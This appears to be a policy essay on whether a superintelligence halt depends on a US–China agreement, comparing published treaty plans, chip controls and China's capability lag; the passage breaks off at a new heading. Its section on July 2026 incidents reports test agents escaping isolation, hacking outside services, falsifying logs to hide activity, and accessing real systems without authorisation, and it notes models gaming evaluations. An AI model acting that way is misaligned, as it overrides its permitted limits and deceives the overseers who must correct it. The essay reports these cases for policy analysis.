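# Whether a global halt on superintelligence depends on an agreement between the United States and China

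## What a halt plan is and why two countries matter most

A halt plan is a proposal to stop the development of superintelligence in stages, beginning with laws in one or a few countries and ending with a worldwide ban under which governments can verify each other's compliance. AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but many leading AI companies say they intend to build one within the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

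A halt is a ban on building more capable general AI until people know how to do it safely. Existing chatbots and coding assistants would stay on the market, as would narrow systems such as those that help doctors with diagnosis. A slowdown, which American commentators often call "pacing", is a weaker measure in which frontier development continues at a speed agreed on by governments or companies.

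### General AI, compute and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the science on AI, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. It uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The most capable of these at any given time are the frontier models, and a halt would freeze them.

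Developers train such a model by having a computer adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its data well. Later rounds of training fit it for particular uses. Training takes an enormous amount of processing power, or compute, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a lawyers' digest of the same report.

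The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the terms in MIRI's *Summary*, nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundredth of what the largest runs that year used. By then, developers had trained about 30 models using more than ten times that limit, starting with GPT-4. Such a halt would therefore require companies to stop something they have been doing since 2023.

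Compute is an imperfect measure, though. Bengio and colleagues note that gains increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, including methods that let a model use more compute while it answers. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so MIRI would restrict some research as well as large training runs. MIRI's proposed controls still focus mainly on chips, because chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, while software is hard to monitor.

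A halt plan is meant to prevent loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's definition, under which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a lower bar, requiring only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. This can happen passively, when people hand over successive important decisions because their competitors do or because they trust the machine, or actively, when a system evades or resists its overseers. Chinese official documents use the phrase even more broadly, so two governments can both warn of loss of control and mean different things.

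### Why advocates want a ban

For most technologies, a regulator sets a safety standard, the maker tests the product, and the maker recalls it if something goes wrong. American AI companies have accepted a voluntary version of this. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes an accord that six of them signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee.

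Advocates of a halt doubt that such rules can work for superintelligence, partly because they doubt the tests. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. Advocates also doubt that a recall would work. *A Narrow Path*, a halt plan aimed at policymakers, starts from the premise that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than humans. If that is right, the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it. MIRI goes further and holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

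The strength of this argument depends on a judgement about systems that don't exist yet, and the Safety Report doesn't settle it. The report recommends no policy, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. It also considers it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically. A government that rejects MIRI's premise will see a halt as nearly all downside, but one that accepts the premise must also accept that it applies "anywhere", so a ban at home can't be enough.

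### The phases, and where consent comes in

The plans differ in detail, but most follow the same sequence, starting with national limits. A country bans the training of more capable general AI on its territory, tracks large stocks of chips and gives an agency the power to enforce the rules. One recent attempt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Companies that broke the law could be forced to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to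 Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, but Congress could pass it without any other government's agreement.

The next phase is an international agreement. This is the first phase that needs another state's consent, because neither the United States nor China can close data centres in the other country by passing a law. Sanders and Casar recognise this limit. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes provisions that would direct the United States to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to keep others from building superintelligence. An agreement also needs verification, so that each party can check that the others are complying, and a way to deal with any state that stays outside and continues development.

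In the last phase, research resumes under supervision while the ban stays in place. In its third stage, *A Narrow Path* aims to develop a science of intelligence and methods for building AI that stays under human control. Other proposals emphasize tool AI, systems that perform defined tasks for people and have no broad powers of their own. The Future of Life Institute would lift a prohibition only after there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

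A country can formally complete the first phase alone, but other countries already matter at that point. The national measures in *A Narrow Path* are meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, which they can do only if every country able to build it adopts them. MIRI's suggested route to a treaty includes a joint commitment by the United States and China in its first stage. Even lawmakers considering a purely domestic ban will want to know what their country's main rival will do.

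### Why the United States and China

American lawmakers see China as that rival. MIRI framed its draft as an agreement between the United States and China, with other countries joining later, because these two lead the world in AI capabilities by a substantial margin. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has spoken of "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States has the advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to the US-funded broadcaster VOA.

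Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, produces. None of the three is Chinese, and Washington has used that fact to restrict China's access to high-end chips. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that Washington does license some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors. A ban would physically have to reach the data centres where developers gather these chips. Most of the very large ones are in the United States, with China second.

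Focusing on two countries is a simplification. Taiwan and the Netherlands could also do a great deal to help or hinder a halt, because a state that can't buy chips or chipmaking machines will struggle to train frontier models. But neither has a developer that rivals the leading American or Chinese ones. If the worry is that someone will keep going after everyone else stops, the United States and China are the obvious candidates.

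In Washington, the usual worry about a halt is that China won't stop, while from Beijing's point of view the United States has to stop first. The United States has the strongest models and most of the compute, so if China halted alone, the frontier would keep advancing much as before and China would fall further behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China also won't agree to a mutual slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib's argument is about a slowdown, but a halt would raise the same difficulty because it would freeze the front-runner's lead at the point when the halt began.

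Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that holding back is rational for either country only if it has enough confidence that something constrains the other too. Each therefore needs an agreement in which it accepts limits because the other does. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, thinks this is possible without trust, given shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. It is less clear whether anyone can build such brakes for AI.

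### The incidents of July 2026

Researchers and advocacy groups had argued over halts and slowdowns for years. A series of incidents that became known in July 2026 did much to bring the argument into politics. The incidents happened while developers were testing their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

OpenAI disclosed in July that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It later acknowledged that they had also accessed four other services. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems, and Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company. Australia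 later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

These incidents plainly were loss of control by the looser definition, at least for a time, because the developers had failed to predict or steer what their agents did. They don't meet the Safety Report's definition, since the companies regained control of their systems. Sanders' office presents the incidents as proof that companies are losing control of their own technology. A defender of ordinary safety rules could answer that Meta's case resulted from a misconfigured test, the kind of mistake that better engineering and outside audits are meant to catch. The incidents don't show which interpretation is right, since none of the systems was a superintelligence, but they did make it much harder to dismiss the subject as science fiction.

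Within weeks, Sanders' office cited the incidents as the reason for the ban bill, and ten House members from both parties cited escaped agents when they asked their leaders to speed up pending AI legislation. By mid-September, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments left that meeting with plans for further talks and a channel for reporting incidents.

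### What the White House means by "super intelligence"

The American name for those talks, the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", is easy to misunderstand. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The new term has the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, so it includes programs that recommend films (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition, though only Congress can change the statute.

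The Chinese account of the same meeting refers only to AI. Spelling doesn't reliably show which meaning is intended, because reporters often write the president's term as one word. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump telling the UN General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He was talking about AI in general, and said in the same speech that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. By November, both senses could appear in one news story. A VOA report calls military AI "SI" and then describes a congresswoman's demand for a ban on artificial superintelligence, in the sense that researchers fear.

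So the appearance of "super intelligence" in an official American document is not evidence that anyone has discussed a halt. Halt plans concern superintelligence in the older sense, and they raise two questions. The first is whether an agreement between the United States and China is necessary, or whether the later phases of a halt, which bind other states, could go ahead without one of the two. The second is whether such an agreement is attainable, given what each government wants, what it fears and what it would let the other inspect. If the agreement is necessary but unattainable, a halt plan can go no further than national law.

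## What the published plans say about China

The claim that a halt "depends on China" can mean three things. The first is that China must sign before anyone stops, which would let it block a halt by doing nothing. The second is that other countries can stop first, but the halt can't become permanent until China signs. In that case, the United States could stop immediately and negotiate afterwards. The third is that someone must keep China from building superintelligence, whether or not it signs. A signed agreement is one way to do this, and coercion is another, at least in theory.

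The published plans differ on which of these they assert, and some assert more than one in different chapters. The plans are good evidence of what their authors think is necessary, but poor evidence that the authors are right, because most of them are advocates and no government has tried what they propose.

### Who could stop first

*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, gives the clearest example of one country stopping first. In his example, the US executive branch asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there, so it would reach some foreign developers. The US government then opens talks with other countries that host AI development, urges them to take similar steps, and tells them it may lift the pause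 if they don't. Within about a year, it also sets up a domestic licensing system.

Under Aguirre's plan, China doesn't have to sign before the United States stops, but a Chinese refusal could end the pause. The first step also demands fairly little of American companies, because Aguirre's compute ceiling is a thousand times higher than the limit in the MIRI agreement. If the largest training runs of 2025 were not far above 10²⁶ FLOP, these companies could have kept all the models they had already built and given up only later ones.

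*A Narrow Path*, the plan from the campaign group ControlAI, also begins with domestic laws. In its Phase 0, countries immediately ban AIs that improve other AIs and systems that can escape their environments, require developers to show that models are bounded and predictable, and license models above a certain size. Any government could pass such laws without China's agreement. But those laws wouldn't bind developers in China, so the plan's aim of preventing superintelligence for 20 years still depends on China adopting them too, or on some other means of stopping Chinese developers.

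MIRI is more pessimistic about the United States pausing first. It sets out its full agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months after an American pause. The paper also lists preparations that the United States could begin at once, though none would stop a training run. They include locating the world's AI chips, setting up a government team to assess models and getting AI companies to share important developments with officials in confidence.

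In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch how the rest might unfold:

- In Stage One, the American and Chinese heads of state issue a joint declaration. It includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.
- In Stage Two, the two governments notify each other before major training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems.
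- In Stage Three, they negotiate the training ban and test ways of verifying it.
- In Stage Four, the ban takes effect.

Two further stages cover the research needed to make superintelligence safe and its eventual development. Until Stage Four, though, both countries can keep training larger models.

Read literally, the plan has nobody stopping until China has agreed. But it is presented as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and the argument for it doesn't require that order. If an American pause gains only six months, it isn't enough by itself, but it could still be a useful first step. Six months is roughly how long Aguirre's negotiators would have before a Chinese company caught up. That estimate dates from 2025, and a different figure could change the case for or against going first.

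Some people at MIRI want to move faster than the staged plan implies. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In a note to the draft, they advise against smaller steps that only keep the option of a shutdown open, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not get much clearer before it is too late.

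The 2026 proposals from the AI industry, including the July employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, are much weaker. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raised the possibility of a conditional, collective pause, so that no company would have to stop while its rivals carried on. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

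Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. American companies could also coordinate among themselves if their government let them. Amodei's proposal needs China only at the step of global cooperation, which is also the step companies are least able to deliver. The conditional pause won't happen if its condition covers Chinese developers and China refuses.

### Where the plans need China's consent

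Under the MIRI agreement, China would have to keep consenting for as long as the halt lasted. Its Executive Council would initially have only two members, the United States and China. The council sets policy, adopts the budget, amends the agreement, and appoints the head of the technical body that runs it day to day. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. Even some training runs below the ban's limit would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, according to MIRI, so a Chinese inspector could hold up an American project that the agreement otherwise allows.

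Under this arrangement, the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory, even if the other suspected it of cheating. The agreement provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site, but the council has to approve each one by consensus, and Scher and colleagues make no exception for a member under suspicion. Either country could also block a formal finding that it had broken the rules.

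The plan partly makes up for this by having each country run its own verification effort, with access to everything the technical body collects. In practice, the agreement between the United States and China would depend on their intelligence services and on how each could respond to a violation. That may be realistic, but it means China's signature alone would settle less than it seems to.

Scher and colleagues designed the council this way because they think no agreement would be viable unless both the United States and China were party to it, and that the strategic interests of both "must be accommodated". They expect a coalition led by the two countries to attract nearly all other states. Without enforcement elsewhere, however, they think a deal between the two would fail once the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

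The agreement can't work unless it covers Taiwan's chip factories, but Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would be unlikely to sign alongside it. Scher and colleagues borrow a solution from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Taiwan isn't a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an arrangement that also involves the United States. A similar arrangement for chips would still need at least China's acquiescence to foreign oversight of an industry on an island it claims, which is a lot to ask in a side agreement.

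The operative articles of the treaty draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* don't name China. The executive council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten for states that the other parties elect. Each member has one vote, and a majority can approve most decisions, including a challenge inspection. A majority could therefore send inspectors to a Chinese site over China's objection, although China would still have a say in who the inspectors were. Any party, including China, could block amendments to the main text.

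The draft doesn't settle whether the treaty could take effect without China. It gives each party 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find its large groups of AI chips and move them into declared facilities, but it has no article on what brings the treaty into force. Treaties normally have one, which specifies how many states, or which ones, must ratify first. Beijing could keep the treaty from binding anyone if that article required China's ratification, but not if it required ratification by any 40 states. The authors say they aren't experts in international law and that negotiators would have to fill in many details.

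MIRI's agreement, which came after the book's draft, replaces a council that could outvote China with one that can't act without it. Scher and colleagues say that the new structure reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", which seems to mean that neither the United States nor China would let other states outvote it on a matter this important. The drawback is that either country can stop the institution from acting.

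Other plans are less exact about consent. *A Narrow Path* sets up international institutions in Phase 1 to keep the controls from collapsing because of geopolitical rivalry or because a state or private group acts alone. Institutions that left out one of the two main rivals would struggle to do that, so in this plan China's consent matters mainly for making the halt last. ControlAI also wants countries to coordinate their response, because it sees dangers in imposing one unilaterally. The plan gives more detail on what governments should ban than on why Beijing would agree.

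The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is weaker than a halt. It would regulate development above a compute threshold and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause it if the risks were unacceptable. *New AI Safety Treaty Paper Out*, a summary of the proposal, states that the treaty would need to include the United States and China to be effective. This requirement leaves open whether one of them could start before the other.

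### If China refuses or leaves

The two MIRI texts contain almost the same provisions on states that don't join. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Parties must help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop development in non-party states. Article VI of the version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds a presumption that parties will refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-party.

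If a state goes ahead anyway, Article XII allows the parties to escalate. They normally begin with trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they may take what the drafts call Protective Actions, which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A single party may act if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

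A country also can't avoid the ban by signing and then withdrawing. Under Article XV, it must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After it withdraws, it remains subject to Protective Actions. So on paper, the ban would apply to China whether it signed, refused or withdrew. This is the strongest form of the claim that someone must prevent China from building superintelligence.

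Much of this machinery would work badly against China itself, for several reasons:

- China has a veto in the Security Council, so an appeal there would go nowhere.
- MIRI expects trade pressure to bring in reluctant states because most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on the United States, China or both. The pressure is much weaker when China is its target and not one of the countries applying it.
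- The military precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, and China does.
- The authors concede that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the NPT.

Scher and colleagues say that a coalition led by the United States and China could suppress other developers, and MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. MIRI also argues that a halt can work without some countries, but it means smaller ones. So although Article XII makes no exception for China, the plan seems to rely on China signing and to reserve force for other countries.

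Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* allows the United States to end its pause if other countries won't follow, whereas in the MIRI texts refusal leads to escalation. A government that fears falling behind will prefer Aguirre's version because it can end the pause, but that option is of little use to a government that believes superintelligence would kill everyone wherever it was built.

| Plan | What can start without China | Where China's consent matters | If China refuses |
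|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Chip tracking, model assessment and other preparations | Nearly every council decision, from the start | Denial of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Unclear, since no article covers entry into force | Joining; after that, others can outvote it on most matters | Much the same as above |
| *A Narrow Path* | National bans and licensing (Phase 0) | International institutions (Phase 1) | The 20-year aim fails unless other means stop Chinese development |
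| *Keep the Future Human* | An American pause above 10²⁷ FLOP | Keeping the pause in place | Washington may lift the pause |
| Amodei's three steps | Outside evaluators and industry coordination | Global cooperation | Company measures could continue, without a global limit |

### The objection that a moratorium would be toothless

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a voluntary moratorium would be ineffective. Without a way to verify compliance or punish cheating, each government would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. The three authors propose relying on deterrence instead. In their view, the AI powers already deter one another, because a state that tries to gain dominance quickly can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert cyberattack and perhaps eventually by striking its data centres.

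*The Coalition* (2025), MIRI's closest thing to a reply, addresses a different issue. It responds to the part of *Superintelligence Strategy* on nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. It objects that nonproliferation doesn't stop superpowers and large companies from developing such AI, whereas MIRI's proposed agreement would. It also argues that deterrence can't work for superintelligence, because so many powerful actors believe they can win the race that no threat will deter them all. It concludes that countries that want to survive must make superintelligence physically impossible to build. MIRI's model is the wartime coalition between enemies, such as Churchill's alliance with the Soviet Union, or the truce in which Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan.

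The articles of the agreement answer the objection better than the essay does. States can choose whether to sign, but those that do accept inspections and monitoring of their chips, and others may use force against a violator, so the agreement is much more than an unverified promise. The difficulty arises if China violates the agreement or never signs it. Scher and colleagues call their own deterrence regime "core to the effectiveness of the agreement", which seems to conflict with the essay's claim that deterrence can't work. The two can be reconciled if threats are meant for states that can be deterred and physical prevention for the rest. But physically preventing China would mean attacking the facilities of a nuclear power, and MIRI's plan would then look much like the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

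The wartime comparison also assumes that both governments already see a common enemy. MIRI admits that a critic could deny that the threat is clear, external or even possible to defeat, and it expects the danger to become clearer with time. It envisions a world in which either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Their clauses on China describe what they would want ready if that changed, but they do not estimate how likely that is.

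## Whether a halt could hold with China outside it

A country that kept developing AI outside a halt would pose more danger the closer it was to the frontier when the others stopped, and the faster it could advance without them. Researchers have measured China's distance from the frontier many times. Its speed under a halt is much harder to predict, because a halt would change the conditions in which Chinese developers have worked so far.

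### How far China trails

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that score, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind. V4 scored level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI used a method from school exams, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. It estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, with a model's chance of success on a task depending on the difference between the two. Cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences,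 abstract reasoning and mathematics counted equally towards the score.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models only two months old. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included two that aren't public. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap than CAISI had found for V4. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched an American model from December 2025 overall, a gap of about six months, and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks, a gap of about four months.

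Some comparisons make the gap look even smaller. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the top American model was only 2.7% ahead in March. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3% in October, using a different set of tests. When Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 in July, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

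A gap in test scores can't be converted into a lag in months, and scores bunch together once a test becomes easy. In CAISI's May evaluation, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on one set of mathematics problems, against 100% for the best American model, but 44% against 78% on a non-public software test. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Rankings also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by September, after American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

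Another common figure, four months, is the lag between the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in May 2026 that the lag had been this long since January. Developers in both countries release both kinds of model, and Epoch AI's data include a closed Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, and an open American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The best open models currently come from China, so the open–closed gap is similar in size to China's lag behind the frontier. But if Chinese companies began keeping their best models closed, the open–closed gap could widen even if China stayed as close to the frontier as before.

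The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also compares open models with closed ones, but only on hacking skills. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks and the higher one from simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. A later estimate by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of AISI's range.

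Even Epoch AI's estimate of four months may be too low for planning. The same finding puts the gap at eight points on its index. Epoch also reports that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points take about seven months. The two figures probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps. None of these estimates include unreleased models, which could make the real gap larger or smaller. For a calculation about China, seven months is a reasonable central estimate and four months is a low one.

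### An illustrative calculation

Suppose every country except China stops. China is *g* months behind the frozen frontier and continues at a fraction *s* of its former pace. If it had been advancing as fast as the frontier until then, it catches up after *g*/*s* months. The table gives example results, not forecasts.

| Months behind (*g*) | Fraction of former pace (*s*) | Months to reach the frozen frontier | Months to go three years' progress further |
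|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 43 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 14 | 86 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 28 | 172 |

When China reached the frozen frontier, its models would be about as good as those Americans were already using on the day of the halt. That could be bad for American security, but the models wouldn't be superintelligent, and nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is. For illustration, the last column is based on an assumed three more years of progress at the old pace, which makes the total (*g* + 36)/*s* months.

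Under that assumption, the dispute over whether China is four or seven months behind hardly matters, because the difference changes the result by only three months if China keeps its full pace. Cutting China's pace to a quarter of that adds more than ten years. The total would still be less than the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims for, which would require keeping China's pace, *s*, below about 0.18.

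The weakest assumption here is that Chinese developers would progress at a constant pace. They could slow down as they ran out of American work to learn from, or speed up if AI took over more of the research. They may also have been gaining on the frontier before the halt. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If Chinese models improved at the same rate as open ones, China would catch up sooner than the table shows.

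### What China would have to build with

Chips are the main limit on China's pace. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China is short of advanced chips and memory, and that its cheap, abundant electricity helps companies run inefficient chips but can't make up for the missing ones. Qian concludes that China couldn't turn its extra power into a consequential lead during an American slowdown. But a halt would last much longer than the slowdowns Qian considers, and China could use that time to build better chips.

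China has already begun to replace American hardware. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted by Mint, says Chinese researchers are getting more out of the hardware available in China, and thinks this could make American restrictions less effective.

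Chinese developers still use a lot of American technology. They buy chips that Washington licenses for sale and may get others from smugglers. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China (Singh 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries without importing anything. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that Singh cites, estimates that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

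On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and access through intermediaries. It can apply to chips that are already abroad if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese customer. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for some American companies.

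The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By rough arithmetic, 750 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations of a very large 2025 training run, but only about six weeks to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. A developer couldn't easily avoid the threshold by splitting one run between several sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together. So the rule could block frontier-scale training on rented chips while still allowing much of the training that MIRI would ban.

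How well the rule works will depend on enforcement, which has a mixed record so far. Officials will consider licence applications case by case, and existing operations have 90 days to seek authorisation, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

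If the rule worked perfectly, China would lose about a quarter of its computing capacity. On the crude assumption that progress is proportional to computing power, China would advance at three-quarters of its previous speed (*s* = 0.75), and a seven-month lag would close in a little over nine months. Reducing *s* to 0.25 would take much more, probably including an end to licensed sales and a lasting failure of China's own chip industry. Ahmed expects the new controls to widen China's lag to as much as nine months, but that forecast assumes that American companies keep advancing. If they halted, China would close the gap even if its progress were badly slowed.

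### The dispute over distillation

Developers can also save computing power by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from advanced US models, according to The Korea Times. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had already accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

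China's Commerce Ministry rejects the charge. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it says the Americans have no actual evidence and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It also points to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. The timing gives the denial some support, since Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 in mid-July. But a developer can use distilled data late in training, so a few weeks might be enough.

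There is some indirect evidence for the American side. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 and found it much weaker at hacking than its general scores would suggest. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Anthropic blocks answers to advanced hacking requests, so anyone copying Claude's outputs would get few examples of that skill. This fits the accusation without proving it, since Moonshot may have put less work into hacking. CAISI also found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which lagged less on cyber tasks than overall.

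How much Chinese developers depend on distilling American models matters for a halt, because American developers would stop producing newer models to copy. Chinese developers could still distil the existing ones, which would stay on the market, so they might catch up at close to full speed. After that, they would have to make new advances themselves. If they depend heavily on distillation, they should slow down just as the danger of superintelligence begins to grow. If they are as self-reliant as the Commerce Ministry says, they might not slow much.

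The more an American hawk attributes China's progress to copying, the less reason they have to fear that China would race ahead after an American halt. They could still worry that China would catch up, which would end the United States' lead even if nobody built anything more dangerous.

### A coalition without China

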